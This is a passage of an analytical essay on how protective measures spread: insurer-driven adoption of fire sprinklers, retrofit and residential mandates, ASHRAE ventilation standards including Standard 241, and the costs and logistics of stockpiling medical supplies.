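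Water sat directly behind Parmelee's cap and kept the solder cool, so the sprinkler was slower to open. In 1882 Frederick Grinnell, whose company installed the system, improved the head by moving the solder away from the water. When insurers tested the two with hot steam in 1884, Grinnell's opened in 15 seconds on average and Parmelee's in 52.

These insurers were mutual companies, owned by the mill owners. *Our history*, by their modern successor FM, begins with Zachariah Allen, a Rhode Island mill owner who made his mill safer and asked his insurer for a lower premium. The insurer refused, so in 1835 he and other owners founded their own company. Members of a mutual share the cost of one another's fires, so they have a reason to inspect one another's mills.

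Sprinklers attracted little notice there until Edward Atkinson became president of the Boston Manufacturers Mutual in 1878. In *The Prevention of Loss by Fire* (1900), Atkinson recalls deciding that larger factories and faster machinery would ruin the mutual system unless something changed. He started quarterly inspections, and around 1880 he told his fellow insurers that sprinklers must become a condition of insurance. Some were sceptical and two were flatly opposed. He relied on the experience of Edward Kilburn and Thomas Borden, manufacturers who had already installed sprinklers on their own initiative. "In ten years more than half the work was done," he writes, and in twenty it was complete.

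If coverage was 50 percent in 1890, and "complete" coverage in 1900 means 99 percent, a logistic curve gives a 10-to-90 time of just under ten years. That is close to the eight years in which 13 large American cities adopted chlorine, even though each mill needed a separate installation. Atkinson's figure overstates adoption among mills as a whole, though, because it covers only insured mills, and the companies could refuse to insure an owner who neglected precautions.

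The insurers also supplied much of the evidence that sprinklers worked. Between 1877 and 1887 they recorded an average loss of $1,081 in 205 fires that started in sprinklered areas, against $17,613 in 759 fires in buildings without sprinklers. When they asked owners about leaks, a common objection to sprinklers, they received 224 replies describing 63 leaks, none of which had done more than slight damage. Inventors took out more than 450 American patents on sprinklers after 1872, and testers had to identify the good ones. By 1918 the ordinary insurers' national board approved only 11 sprinkler heads.

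Tests could not show how a sprinkler head would age. Charles Woodbury, who ran the 1884 trials, concluded that lead was the only material that had worked for the valves of fast-opening heads. After 20 to 30 years the lead tended to stick. Inspectors condemned all of Grinnell's early metal-valve heads, and owners who thought they had bought permanent protection had to replace them.

Insurers outside the mutuals were slower. A committee of ordinary American insurance companies praised the idea in 1875, but the companies did little for ten years. In Britain, Parmelee's brother George arrived in 1881 and staged fires in Bolton to win over mill owners. In March 1882 he lit a pile of shavings inside an old cotton mill whose floors had soaked up fifty years of oil. The first sprinkler head opened after a minute and a half, and the fire was out within three and a half. Yet Parmelee equipped no more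 than 20 British factories in 1882 and 1883.

Orders picked up once insurers cut premiums for buildings with sprinklers. James Lane, who managed a Manchester mutual insurer, offered 20 percent off. The established companies, which set their rates jointly, disapproved, and some argued that reducing risks was not an insurer's job. Then they began losing customers, and competition pushed the discount to 80 percent by 1888. In January of that year Britain had 338 installations finished or in progress, 262 of them in cotton and thread mills. The number had roughly doubled every year since the end of 1883. The discounts were probably not the only cause, since Mather and Platt, a large engineering firm, had begun selling Grinnell's better sprinkler head in the same years.

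### Working out the payback

Suppose that a mill of 100,000 square feet needs 1,000 heads. Dana reports that a complete installation once cost $3 to $4 a head, so $3.50 makes a total of $3,500. In 1878 Atkinson's company wrote $43 million of insurance and collected $366,000 in premiums, or about 85 cents for every $100 insured. A $200,000 policy would have cost about $1,700 a year. Wormald thought sprinklers always deserved a 50 percent discount, which would have saved the owner $850 a year:

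payback = 3,500/(0.5 × 1,700) ≈ 4.1 years

Sprinklers would have paid for themselves in about ten years with Lane's first discount of 20 percent, and in less than three years with a discount of 80 percent. The installation price mattered as much. At the 1918 price of $10 a head, which Dana expected to be temporary, an owner with a 50 percent discount would have needed almost twelve years to recover the cost.

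The example combines American prices with British discounts and leaves out interest and upkeep. It also overstates the saving for members of American mutuals, who already got part of their premiums back as dividends. Even so, a mill owner who expected to stay in business had good reason to agree.

Sprinklers are still a good investment for some owners. IIABA, an American association of insurance agents, estimates that they pay for themselves in one to three years in high-hazard buildings. Schofield (1974) examined two industrial buildings and two shops in Britain, all much smaller than those that usually had sprinklers. Fire losses had raised insurance premiums over the previous decade, and Schofield found that the savings on premiums, together with tax allowances, made the investment worthwhile.

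### Where the savings ran out

A discount is a share of the premium, so it is worth little for buildings that cost little to insure against fire, such as a school or a concrete office tower. In 1886 Lane offered owners of low-risk property a 50 percent discount because he saw that 25 or 30 percent would not persuade them. In rented or newly built property, the person who pays for the sprinklers may not be the one who pays the premium. A discount on property insurance also doesn't reflect the lives that sprinklers save, which matter most in a school, a hotel or a home.

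Engineers knew early on that sprinklers saved lives as well as property, but buildings where the danger was mainly to people got few of them. The first American installation standard, published in 1896 by the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), was meant to reduce property loss, according to a primer from the International Code Council, which publishes model building codes. By 1916 an NFPA committee was already arguing that sprinklers saved lives (Schulte 2013, *Fire Protection History-Part 183*). In a discussion of schools from the same year, speakers described sprinklers installed for the children's safety and not to save on insurance, but St. Louis had none in its schools (Schulte 2013, *Fire Protection History-Part 182*). Sprinklered schools were still fairly rare in 1990, according to *Fire Code Tools Can Lead to More Fire Sprinkler Protection*, an article from the National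 Fire Sprinkler Association, a trade body. One school district agreed to correct every fault that inspectors found, but refused in advance to put sprinklers in its existing buildings.

Before the early 1970s, designers of high-rises also did without sprinklers, relying instead on fire-resistant construction, an alarm and a standpipe, a fixed pipe to which firefighters connect their hoses. Schulte (2007), in *The Fire Service in Transition*, names the World Trade Center towers in New York and the John Hancock building in Chicago among those built without sprinklers. Schulte (2005), in *The NIST WTC Investigation Draft Final Report*, argues that the obstacle was cost. Code writers reduced this cost through "trade-offs", which let developers who install sprinklers spend less on other fire protection, such as fire-resistant construction. This saving resembled the mill owners' discount but applied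 only to new buildings.

### Deadlines for existing buildings

Deadly fires gave officials a reason to act where premiums had not persuaded owners to install sprinklers. IIABA traces officials' interest in sprinklers for saving lives to the 1942 fire at Boston's Cocoanut Grove nightclub, which killed 492 people, and the 1946 fire at Atlanta's Winecoff Hotel, which killed 119.

Most building rules apply only to new construction, so protection spreads only as fast as new buildings replace old ones. A retrofit law sets a deadline for existing buildings. Philadelphia passed one after a fire in February 1991 at One Meridian Plaza, an office tower. The fire killed three firefighters and burned upwards from the 22nd floor to the 30th, where a tenant had installed sprinklers. The law gave owners of commercial high-rises until 1997 to install sprinklers. New York City allowed much longer. Local Law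 26 of 2004, which followed the attack on the World Trade Center, gave owners of office buildings at least 100 feet tall fifteen years, until July 2019.

Legislators often postpone deadlines for retrofitting sprinklers when the people who would pay are also voters. Florida moved its deadline for high-rise condominiums from 2014 to the end of 2019, and then to 2024. Flat owners have to share a large bill, and workers have to run pipes through occupied homes. By IIABA's rule of thumb, retrofitting costs about 50 percent more than installing sprinklers during construction.

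NFPA Journal (2021) reports that sprinklers were present in 21 percent of reported high-rise fires in 1985–89 and 48 percent in 2014–18. If coverage follows the logistic curve, k is 0.043 and going from 10 to 90 percent takes about a hundred years. The estimate is rough because the share of fires that occur in sprinklered buildings is not the same as the share of buildings with sprinklers. High-rises have had more disasters, laws and publicity than most buildings, yet their coverage has grown only about a tenth as fast as it did in the insured mills.

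England responded to its worst recent fire mainly with rules for new buildings. On 14 June 2017 a fire that began in a fourth-floor kitchen at Grenfell Tower, a London block without sprinklers, spread up the combustible cladding and killed 72 people. In 2020 the government lowered the height above which new blocks of flats must have sprinklers from 30 metres to 11 metres. It did not require owners to add them to existing blocks like Grenfell, and spent its money mostly on replacing dangerous cladding. Replacing cladding helps prevent fire from spreading up the outside of a building, but does little about a kitchen fire that stays indoors. Wales has required sprinklers in all new homes since 2016.

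### New homes and their builders

In 1973 a national commission reported in *America Burning* that structure fires killed about 8,000 Americans a year, nine out of ten of them in their homes. An NFPA subcommittee then wrote a standard for home sprinkler systems. About 25 years later, fewer than 3 percent of one- and two-family houses had sprinklers, according to a paper from NIST, the US standards institute.

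The International Residential Code, the model that most American states adapt for their rules on houses, added a sprinkler requirement in 2009. The requirement was to take effect in 2011 (Ermides, 2009, *Fire Sprinklers*). A model code has no legal force until a state or city adopts it, and lawmakers can remove any part. Texas barred its cities in 2009 from requiring sprinklers in new houses. Pennsylvania let the requirement take effect in January 2011 and repealed it that spring. California and Maryland kept it.

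The Home Fire Sprinkler Coalition's *FY23 Fire Prevention & Safety Grant Summary Report* (2026) blames such removals on lobbying and misinformation by the home building industry, though this is a campaign group's view of its opponents. NFSA (2020), which also supports sprinklers, says estate agents and some residents object too, because they expect house prices to rise.

Sprinklers cost little compared with the price of a house, but the buyer recovers the cost slowly. *Home Fire Sprinklers*, a leaflet from the City of Portage, Wisconsin, cites a 2013 study that found an average cost of $1.35 per sprinklered square foot in a new home. At that rate, a house of 2,000 square feet would cost $2,700 to protect. If the insurer took 10 percent off a premium of $1,500, the owner would save $150 a year and recover the cost in 18 years, against about four for the mill. Many families would have moved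 by then, and the builder would get none of the saving. Fire rates and prices also vary from place to place, so when Boulder City (2025), in Nevada, had consultants rework a national study of costs and benefits, they had to substitute local figures for fires, deaths, premiums and installation prices.

Builders' stronger argument, compared with the one about price, is that the rule covers the homes that need it least. New houses have hardwired smoke alarms and modern wiring. NFSA's *Maryland Leads by Example* (2025) reports that fire deaths in Maryland fell from 84 in 2023 to 73 in 2024, and credits the state's 2012 requirement. But a one-year change in so small a number is weak evidence that the requirement worked. The article also reports that 79 percent of the 2024 deaths were in residential properties, mostly in homes built before 2012 that had no sprinklers. The requirement can't help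 the people in those homes. Advocates can reasonably answer that today's new houses will be old one day, and that sprinkler pipes are much cheaper to install while the walls are open.

### Coverage today

No national register counts the buildings that have sprinklers, so the usual measure is the share of reported fires in which sprinklers were present. *U.S. Experience with Sprinklers* (Ahrens, 2017), an NFPA study, puts that share at 10 percent for 2010–14. *Sprinklers Work. So Why Don't All Buildings Have Them?* (BuildOps, 2025), an article for contractors, gives 11 percent, or nearly 53,000 fires a year, for 2017–21, citing the NFPA's latest study.

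Homes bring the average down. The Pennsylvania Office of the State Fire Commissioner's *Fire Sprinkler Safety for Homeowners* cites an NFPA figure of 23,675 home fires a year with sprinklers present, or 7 percent of all home fires. That leaves about 29,300 fires a year with sprinklers present in other buildings. Dividing the total and home counts by their percentages implies about 482,000 structure fires a year, 338,000 of them in homes and 144,000 elsewhere. Sprinklers were therefore present in about 20 percent of fires in other buildings. Because the published percentages are rounded, the true figure could be between about 16 and 30 percent.

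| Reported US fires | Share with sprinklers present |
|---|---|
| All structures, 2010–14 | 10% |
| All structures, 2017–21 | 11% |
| Homes, 2017–21 | 7% |
| Other buildings, 2017–21 | about 20%, by subtraction |
| High-rises, 1985–89 | 21% |
| High-rises, 2014–18 | 48% |

### How many lives they save

Estimates of how much sprinklers reduce fire deaths have grown over time. NFPA's *U.S. Experience With Sprinklers* (2005) concluded that sprinklers cut the chance of dying in a fire by half to three-quarters. Ahrens found that the death rate per 1,000 reported fires was 87 percent lower with sprinklers than in places with no automatic extinguishing system. Xplorlabs' *Fire Sprinkler Use and Efficiency* (2024) gives a 90 percent reduction for 2017–21, also based on NFPA data.

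These are comparisons between different buildings, and sprinklers are only one of the differences. A sprinklered building is more likely to be new, with better alarms, exits and fire doors. Messerschmidt, in *Fire Safety in the US since 1980*, gives average deaths per 1,000 reported home fires for 2014–18 that show how much alarms matter:

| Protection in the home | Deaths per 1,000 reported fires |
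|---|---|
| No smoke alarm or automatic extinguishing system | 12.0 |
| Battery alarm only | 7.8 |
| Any smoke alarm, no extinguishing system | 5.9 |
| Hardwired alarm and sprinkler | 1.1 |

Homes with sprinklers and a hardwired alarm had a death rate 91 percent lower than homes with neither an alarm nor an extinguishing system, and 81 percent lower than homes with any alarm. The best comparison would be with homes that had hardwired alarms alone. Battery alarms raise the average for all alarms to 5.9, so the rate for hardwired alarms must be lower, and the gain from adding sprinklers must be less than 81 percent. The figures also do not adjust for any differences between residents, such as age, income or smoking.

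On the other hand, NFPA Journal (2024) notes that its rates are based on whether a system was reported as present, not whether it operated, so they may understate what a working system does. Reports that collect successful cases cannot settle how well sprinklers work either. The Fire Protection Association's *Latest review showcases sprinkler successes* (2026) describes a British review of 86 fires, chosen largely because people had reported them to a sprinkler trade association.

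Sprinklers very probably save many lives in the buildings that have them. The mechanism is clear, and Xplorlabs reports that 94 percent of fires in sprinklered structures stayed in the room or object where they began. But sprinklers explain little of the fall in American fire deaths. By NIST's figures, annual deaths halved to about 4,000 in the 25 years after *America Burning*, while fewer than 3 percent of one- and two-family houses had sprinklers. Smoke alarms are a more likely cause of much of the decline. A battery alarm needs no pipes or water supply, and a householder can install one in a few minutes.

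## Protection written into building standards: ventilation

Large modern buildings normally have fans and ducts, whereas few homes have sprinkler pipes. Outdoor air dilutes exhaled viruses, and filters can remove them from recirculated air. Owners can often bring in more outdoor air by adjusting a damper, the flap that admits it, without opening a wall. Better ventilation should therefore spread faster than sprinklers did, but the air a building gets depends on the rule in force when it was designed and on how well staff have maintained the equipment. In 2023, American engineers wrote a standard for controlling airborne infection in buildings in about six months, but in 2026 they were still asking code writers to refer to it.

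### From a table of rates to moving air

American ventilation rules mostly start with ASHRAE, a professional society of heating and cooling engineers. Its volunteer committees publish Standard 62.1, which sets the minimum flow of outdoor air for offices, classrooms, restaurants and other kinds of room. States and cities decide whether to put these minimums into their building codes, as they do with the sprinkler rule for houses. A designer then works out how much air each room needs, a contractor installs the fans and sets the dampers, and the building's staff run the equipment for decades.

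Early editions were hard to turn into law. In the ASHRAE Journal podcast *Ventilation in Theory vs. Ventilation in Practice*, Andrew Persily, a government engineer who later chaired the committee, recalls that they contained interesting discussions and a lot of "shoulds". In 1992 ASHRAE formed a new committee and told it to write only requirements that an inspector could enforce. Ten years later the committee had passed some changes but had not finished a complete version in code language.

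The standard can also affect designers where no code refers to it. BuildingGreen, a trade publication, describes Standard 62 as the "standard-of-care" that lawyers apply to designers when a building has poor air quality. But if an owner leaves an old system alone, there is no designer to hold to account. Meghan McNulty, an engineer who assesses existing buildings, says on the podcast that a legal minimum soon becomes the target, even though a building that only just meets it is "the worst possible building you are legally allowed to build".

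### How the required rate fell and rose again

Engineers measure ventilation in cubic feet per minute (cfm) per person. One cfm is about half a litre per second. From the 1890s, American engineers aimed for 30 cfm for health reasons, according to *Recommitting to Ventilation Standards for Healthy Indoor Air Quality* (2025), Harvard Healthy Buildings' summary of a commentary by the public health researcher Joseph Allen. ASHRAE's first Standard 62, in 1973, cut this target by half or more, basing the new figure partly on the air needed to control body odour.

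The 1973 standard gave a minimum and a higher recommended rate for each kind of room. In rooms without smoke or other strong pollution, the minimum was 5 cfm and the recommended rate was usually 7 to 10, according to *Ventilation for acceptable indoor air quality*, a 1989 account by Janssen, who chaired the committee that revised the standard. In 1975 ASHRAE published its first energy standard for buildings, which recommended using the minimums. *The sick building syndrome*, a medical review, attributes the drop to 5 cfm to the oil embargo. Janssen's dates suggest that the ventilation standard already included the low figure, and that the push to save energy made it normal practice.

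When the standard came up for review in 1978, one of the committee's aims was to justify the minimum rates. It found no data showing that 5 cfm was too little in a room without smokers, so the 1981 edition kept that rate and set a higher one for rooms where people could smoke, such as 20 cfm in offices. Some designers then assumed that a third of the occupants smoked and averaged the two rates to get (1/3 × 20) + (2/3 × 5) = 10 cfm, half of what the committee intended. Developers who did not yet have tenants could assume that nobody would smoke and buy smaller cooling equipment.

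New research soon provided the missing evidence against 5 cfm. At that rate, more than 20 percent of people entering a room noticed unpleasant body odour, and it took 15 cfm to satisfy them. Doctors also found that recruits at four US Army training centres had at least 45 percent more respiratory infections in energy-efficient barracks from the late 1970s and early 1980s than in older barracks. The new barracks took 5 percent of their supply air from outdoors, against up to 40 percent in the old ones. Janssen calculated that, at a supply of 36 cfm per recruit, this meant 1.8 cfm of outdoor air in the new barracks and 14.4 in the old. The barracks may have differed in other ways, and 1.8 cfm was far below even the 1981 standard, so the comparison is weak evidence about the difference between 5 and 15 cfm. The committee nevertheless took it, together with the odour research, as grounds for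 a minimum of 15 cfm.

The committee also had to answer the argument that more outdoor air would use too much energy. Eto and Meyer, of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, simulated a typical office building in 13 North American cities and found that raising outdoor air from 5 to 20 cfm per person would increase energy operating costs by less than 5 percent. If that is right, offices had saved very little by cutting their outdoor air. A classroom holds more people per square foot, so the extra air would probably cost a school more.

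| Edition or period | Outdoor air per person | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| From the 1890s | 30 cfm | Health |
| 1973 | 5 cfm minimum in clean rooms, usually 7–10 recommended | Body odour |
| 1975 energy standard | The 1973 minimums | Saving energy |
| 1981 | 5 cfm, or 20 in offices that allowed smoking | No data against 5 cfm |
| 1989 | 15 cfm minimum, 20 in offices | Odour and the barracks infections |
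| Since 2004 | About 17 cfm in a typical office | Odour from people and from building materials |

The reversal took six years. The review began in 1983, and *Ventilation Standard Draft Out for Review* (Janssen and Grimsrud, 1986) presented a draft with the 15 cfm minimum, but ASHRAE did not publish the new edition until 1989. In the meantime, designers could keep using the old minimums, and many of the buildings they designed that way are still in use.

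Carbon dioxide gives a simple way to check the flow, because people breathe it out at a fairly steady rate. If the air in a room is well mixed, its concentration settles at

C = C_out + G/Q

where C_out is the concentration outdoors, G is the flow of carbon dioxide that each person breathes out and Q is the flow of outdoor air per person. With G at 0.0105 cfm and 300 parts per million outdoors, 15 cfm gives 1,000 parts per million and 20 cfm gives 825, which are Janssen's figures. Outdoor air now contains over 420 parts per million, so 15 cfm gives about 1,120.

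The same equation roughly describes a virus that an infected person breathes out. Outdoor air contains almost none of it, so the indoor concentration is proportional to 1/Q, and raising the flow from 5 to 15 cfm cuts the concentration by up to two-thirds. The actual reduction is smaller because some of the virus settles or dies regardless of the flow. The equation also fails at close range, where one person breathes in what another has just breathed out.

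When Persily's committee reconsidered the rates in the 1990s, it debated how much air was needed to control infection and decided it did not know enough to set a figure. Most of the research it relied on came from offices and test chambers, and the members used their judgement to extend it to schools and other buildings.

### Standard 241: six months to write

The COVID-19 pandemic led to a separate standard on infection. On 7 December 2022, ASHRAE (2022) announced that its board would support a standard against airborne pathogens, with the goal of finishing it within six months. The committee completed its work about four months after it first met. ASHRAE (2023) announced the approval of Standard 241 on 24 June and published the standard on 7 July. Approval came 199 days after the board's commitment, while the 1989 revision of the ventilation standard took about eleven times as long.

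The deadline was probably the main reason for the speed. ASHRAE may also have saved time by issuing Standard 241 without the American National Standards Institute approval that its main ventilation standard has. Even so, the standard came out more than three years after the pandemic began and six weeks after the US government ended its public health emergency, and most of that delay came before anyone started writing it.

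Standard 241 adds a second way of running a building. In ordinary times the building has to meet the usual ventilation standard. When the risk of infection is high, its staff switch to an "infection risk management mode", in which each room must get a minimum flow of equivalent clean air per person. The minimum is 30 cfm in an office and 40 in a classroom. Equivalent clean airflow is the flow of virus-free air that would dilute the virus as much as all the building's measures do together. The California Department of Public Health's *Interim Guidance for Ventilation Filtration and Air Quality in Indoor Environments* gives a formula for it:

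equivalent clean airflow per person = (outdoor air + recirculated air × filter efficiency + clean air from portable units)/number of people

Suppose a classroom holds 25 people and so needs 25 × 40 = 1,000 cfm of clean air. Outdoor air at 15 cfm per person supplies 375. If the system also recirculates 800 cfm through a filter that catches half of the particles that carry the virus, it adds 400. A portable air cleaner could supply the remaining 225 cfm, so the school can meet the standard without heating more outdoor air or replacing its ducts. A carbon dioxide monitor would not register the improvement, because filters don't remove carbon dioxide and the reading would still reflect only the 15 cfm of outdoor air per person.

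The evidence that cleaner air prevents infections is weaker than the evidence that adding clean air dilutes airborne pathogens. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (2024) presented a review that began with 14,000 papers on environmental measures and kept 19. Twelve covered ventilation and four covered air cleaning, and the reviewers had low confidence in all the results because so many other factors could have affected them. A school that improves its air can measure only the airflow and has no quick way to count the infections it has prevented, whereas a waterworks could count bacteria before and after chlorination. The committee therefore had to rely largely on calculating how the dose falls as clean air increases.

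### Who uses it in 2026

Three years after its publication, use of Standard 241 is mostly voluntary. The California health guidance uses its filter efficiencies, but only as advice to building managers. In its *2026-27 Public Policy Priorities*, ASHRAE asks for model building codes that refer to Standard 241 and its other current standards. It also asked the Washington State Board of Health to include Standard 241 in its rule on school safety.

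The latest version of LEED, a voluntary rating scheme for green buildings, gives one point to new buildings that can supply the Standard 241 airflow, according to LEEDuser, a guide to the scheme. A building needs 40 points for the lowest rating, so its owner can easily earn them in other ways. LEED has also offered a pilot credit of one point to existing buildings that plan for the high-risk mode. These points encourage owners who already care about air quality, but they don't repay the cost.

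The standard also does not define when a period of high risk begins, as the Berkeley presentation points out, so a health department or the owner has to decide. An owner who waits for the first local cases may lose weeks, which matters in an epidemic that doubles every few days. *Bridging the Gaps* (English and Zaatari, 2025) notes that the standard's 25 types of space do not match those in the standards designers already use, so a designer has to decide which rate applies to a room before calculating anything.

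### Stock turnover

A mandate that covered only new buildings would spread as fast as owners replaced old ones. ASHRAE's main ventilation standard is written for new buildings, additions and certain changes to existing buildings, according to the society's fact sheet *Standard 62.1-2022*. Suppose owners replace 1.5 percent of the building stock each year, and each replacement removes a building that does not comply. Coverage would then reach 10 percent after 6.7 years, 30 percent after 20 years (20 × 1.5) and 90 percent after 60 years. The 10-to-90 time would be about 53 years, close to that of American railways.

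If owners also retrofit some of the remaining buildings each year, the two rates add up:

coverage = (r + f) × t

Here r is the share of the stock that owners replace each year, f is the share they retrofit and t is the number of years since the rule took effect. Coverage cannot exceed 100 percent.

| Buildings retrofitted each year | Coverage after 10 years | Coverage after 20 years | Years to 90 percent |
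|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 30% | 60 |
| 2% of the stock | 35% | 70% | 26 |
| 5% of the stock | 65% | 100% | 14 |
| 7.5% of the stock | 90% | 100% | 10 |

To cover 90 percent of buildings in ten years, owners would have to retrofit five times as many buildings as they replace. To do it in five years, they would have to retrofit 16.5 percent of all buildings each year, eleven times as many as they replace.

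The calculation with no retrofits slightly overestimates coverage, because owners would also replace some buildings that already comply. If they replaced buildings at random, coverage after 20 years would be 1 − 0.985^20, or 26 percent. The calculation also leaves out the time between publishing a standard and making it law. If a state took six years to put the standard into its code, only 14 of the 20 years would count, and the original calculation would give 21 percent.

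Ventilation has some advantages over sprinklers here. Fans and cooling units wear out much sooner than buildings. If they last 20 years, a rule that applied whenever an owner replaced them would reach about 5 percent of buildings a year. Some improvements don't need new equipment. Janssen expected most existing systems to meet the 1989 rates through changes in operation. McNulty has met building operators who insisted that their systems could not take MERV 13 filters, which catch many of the fine particles that carry viruses, although operators of similar systems nearby had used them for years. In such cases the retrofit means ordering a different filter at the next change, and the main obstacle is that the staff believe it can't be done.

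These quick retrofits require a central system with fans strong enough to push air through a denser filter. A building that relies on opening windows has no ducts to put a filter in, so its owner has to build a system or buy portable units.

### What the equipment delivers

Coverage by a ventilation standard also overstates how much air people get. Persily began measuring ventilation by releasing a harmless gas into buildings and timing how fast it disappeared. He found that airflows were "all over the place" and often matched neither the design nor the standard.

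The best-known American survey is the Environmental Protection Agency's BASE study, which examined 100 randomly selected office spaces, mostly in the mid-1990s. In half of the buildings, the inspectors could not find the minimum outdoor airflow the designer had specified, so nobody there could check whether the system was meeting it. Persily recalls that many of the others fell below their design value. Many also exceeded it, because some systems bring in extra outdoor air in mild weather to save on cooling, so a building can be well ventilated in spring and fall short in winter. He also noticed that buildings with cleaner mechanical rooms were more likely to get their intended airflow.

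Ventilation faults can persist for years because people rarely notice a lack of outdoor air. McNulty measured the supply to a day-care centre and an office in the same Florida building, which were supposed to share one outdoor intake. The air in the duct was cool even though it was summer, because the office was drawing air from the day-care centre and almost none from outside. Nobody knew how long this had been happening. A failed light is obvious and an inspection can find a closed sprinkler valve, but finding a ventilation fault requires measuring the airflow.

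A ventilation system can also spread infection while running as designed. Asimov Press' *The Battle For Better Air* describes a 1903 study of the House of Commons, done after an influenza outbreak. A doctor read Shakespeare aloud for an hour in the empty chamber, surrounded by dishes for growing any bacteria that landed on them. More colonies grew with the ventilation on than with it off.

The turnover calculation should also account for whether systems work, by multiplying coverage by the share of systems that deliver the required flow. If half of them did, only 15 percent of all buildings would be protected after 20 years, rather than the 30 percent that met the rule. Repairs can improve protection sooner than new standards, since a mechanic can restore outdoor air to an old building in a day, while a new standard may not reach it for decades. McNulty and Persily both recommend fixing broken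 systems before debating the ideal rate. Restoring some outdoor air where there was none brings a much larger benefit than adding 5 percent to a working supply.

### Schools, pandemic money and state laws

Schools have a lot to gain from cleaner air, since children spend hours together in crowded rooms. In April 1974 one pupil with measles set off 60 cases in 14 other classrooms at an American elementary school where 97 percent of the children were vaccinated. Investigators blamed the two central units that circulated air among the 28 classrooms of the main wing. Their pleated paper filters removed only 12 to 30 percent of the particles small enough to breathe in. Better filters in those two units could have protected the whole wing.

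The White House's *Departments and Agencies Commit to Cleaner Indoor Air Across the Nation* (2022) reported that the American Rescue Plan, which Congress passed in March 2021, made hundreds of billions of dollars available for reducing the spread of COVID-19. Ventilation in schools and government buildings was one of many permitted uses, so the total does not show how much was spent on it. Schools had until September 2024 to commit their share. A deadline like that favours equipment that a district can buy quickly over rebuilding ducts, which needs engineers and often an empty building. The White House also invited building owners to take a voluntary pledge to improve their air.

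Some states went beyond pledges and passed laws. California's AB 841, passed in 2020, pays for public schools to assess and improve their ventilation and requires them to fit MERV 13 filters and carbon dioxide monitors. AB 2232, passed in 2022, requires schools to meet updated ventilation and filtration standards "where feasible", according to the Brown University Pandemic Center's *Toward Cleaner Indoor Air*. Both laws apply to existing buildings, but a school with an old system can argue that improvements aren't feasible, and the schools that most need them are the most likely to do so. The monitors help with upkeep because a teacher can see when outdoor air has stopped coming in, but they can't show whether anyone has changed the filters.

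Efforts to pass more laws continued in 2026. ASHRAE's *Minutes, Government Affairs Committee Spring Meeting* (2026) include a January report that one of the society's technical committees was working on a two-part project about indoor air legislation for schools. In April, the Government Affairs Committee ran short of time and postponed approving its policy brief on indoor air quality.

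## Buying protection in advance: stockpiles of masks, vaccines and medicines

Better ventilation depends on thousands of building owners, but a government can buy masks, vaccines and medicines in one decision and keep them in a warehouse. Buying them before an emergency gets the slow stages of deployment, from proof to manufacture, done in advance, so only delivery remains. In March 2020, managers of the US Strategic National Stockpile shipped 90 percent of their pandemic supplies in 13 days. But they had fewer than 13 million of the respirators that hospital staff needed, and the estimated need in a severe pandemic was 3.5 billion.

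### Getting the goods out

Congress first funded the American stockpile in 1998, to prepare for chemical and biological attacks. It holds vaccines, antibiotics, antidotes and equipment to top up state and local supplies when those run out. According to *The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned to Respond Effectively* (2023), an audit by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, managers keep ready-packed containers around the country for use within 12 hours of an attack with an unknown agent. For an influenza pandemic, they planned to send supplies to every state in three shipments over 28 days. They used that plan for COVID-19 and finished in less than half the time.

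The European Union's reserve, rescEU, has a similar deadline. National authorities store the goods and must be able to send them out within 12 hours. The European Court of Auditors' *The Union Civil Protection Mechanism's rescEU reserve* (2026) found that every authority the auditors visited was ready to do so.

Some threats leave less time for delivery than others. The European Commission's *Preparing the EU for the next health crisis* (2025) notes that patients need antidotes to chemical agents as soon as possible after exposure, so hospitals or local authorities have to keep stocks nearby. Smallpox allows more time because symptoms appear 7 to 17 days after exposure and people are not contagious until the rash appears (HHS, 2001). Health workers can trace each patient's contacts and vaccinate them with doses from a distant warehouse.

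### What a reserve costs each year

Most of the cost of a stockpile comes after the first purchase, because the goods expire. If the owner replaces them evenly over time, the yearly cost is

yearly cost = units × unit price / shelf life in years

Suppose a government wants to keep 100 million respirators, each costing $30 and lasting ten years. These figures are invented, and the price is closer to that of a reusable respirator than a disposable one. The government would have to replace 10 million respirators a year, at a cost of $300 million before storage. If tests showed that the respirators lasted fifteen years, the annual cost would fall to $200 million.

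Extending shelf life is one of the cheapest ways to improve a stockpile. American smallpox vaccine was still potent in 2001, although its makers had stopped production in 1983. The European Commission is working with the European Medicines Agency on a programme to test goods close to expiry and keep those that still meet the standards.

Storage is a large expense for machines and a smaller one for medicines. The European Court of Auditors describes a national stockpile of medical goods and equipment against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attack, whose managers need €10 million for storage alone, or up to €68 million for full upkeep, including replacing perishable items. In the United States, HHS expected to pay a contractor $111 million a year to store, maintain and repair its roughly 158,000 ventilators, or about $700 each per year even if nobody used them.

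Managers can avoid some waste by rotation, which means sending goods to ordinary users before they expire and buying fresh ones. Rotation works only up to a certain size:

largest stock without waste = yearly ordinary use × years in storage

If hospitals use 30 million masks a year and stockpile managers send them each mask after four years in storage, the managers can keep 120 million masks in stock without throwing any away. A pandemic reserve may need to be much larger, because demand in a pandemic is many times the ordinary level. Rotating stock this way also doesn't work for antidotes or smallpox vaccine, which hardly anyone uses in normal times.

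Officials disagree about whether manufacturers should store the stockpiles. The Commission recommends this for bulky goods such as masks, because the maker can rotate them through its normal sales and the reserve never goes out of date. US stockpile managers ended their contracts for this in 2017 because they found them poor value or unhelpful for preparedness. They told GAO, the US Congress's audit office, that having a vendor manage and rotate protective equipment generally costs more than storing it themselves (*Public Health Preparedness*, 2022). They thought vendor storage suited an expensive drug with a short shelf life. The American view is more convincing for masks, because it comes from experience and the Commission's list of advantages omits the fee a manufacturer would charge.

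Another option is to stockpile active ingredients. The Commission says that some stay stable for up to 20 years, far longer than most finished drugs. However, manufacturers then have to turn them into medicine during the emergency, when speed matters most. HHS planned to stockpile 25 such ingredients during the COVID-19 pandemic but had cancelled the effort by March 2022.

### Guessing the threat

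Buyers of a stockpile have to guess what will happen years ahead, whereas the operators of a chlorine plant, which runs every day, soon learn whether it works. Before 2020, American plans concentrated on anthrax, smallpox, nerve agents, radiation and influenza. The planners assumed that doctors would recognise pandemic influenza by its symptoms, so they saw no need to stockpile diagnostic tests. But the coronavirus spread partly through people without symptoms, which made tests vital.

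Stockpiling respirators takes less guessing than stockpiling a smallpox vaccine, which works only against smallpox and its close relatives, because respirators work against anything that spreads through the air, including a new pathogen. But the stockpile's advisers recommended spending on products that the government could not buy quickly in an emergency, and respirators were on sale everywhere. That policy made sense for an anthrax attack on one city, because factories elsewhere would still have masks to sell, but in a pandemic every country tries to buy masks at the same time.

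### Smallpox vaccine for every American

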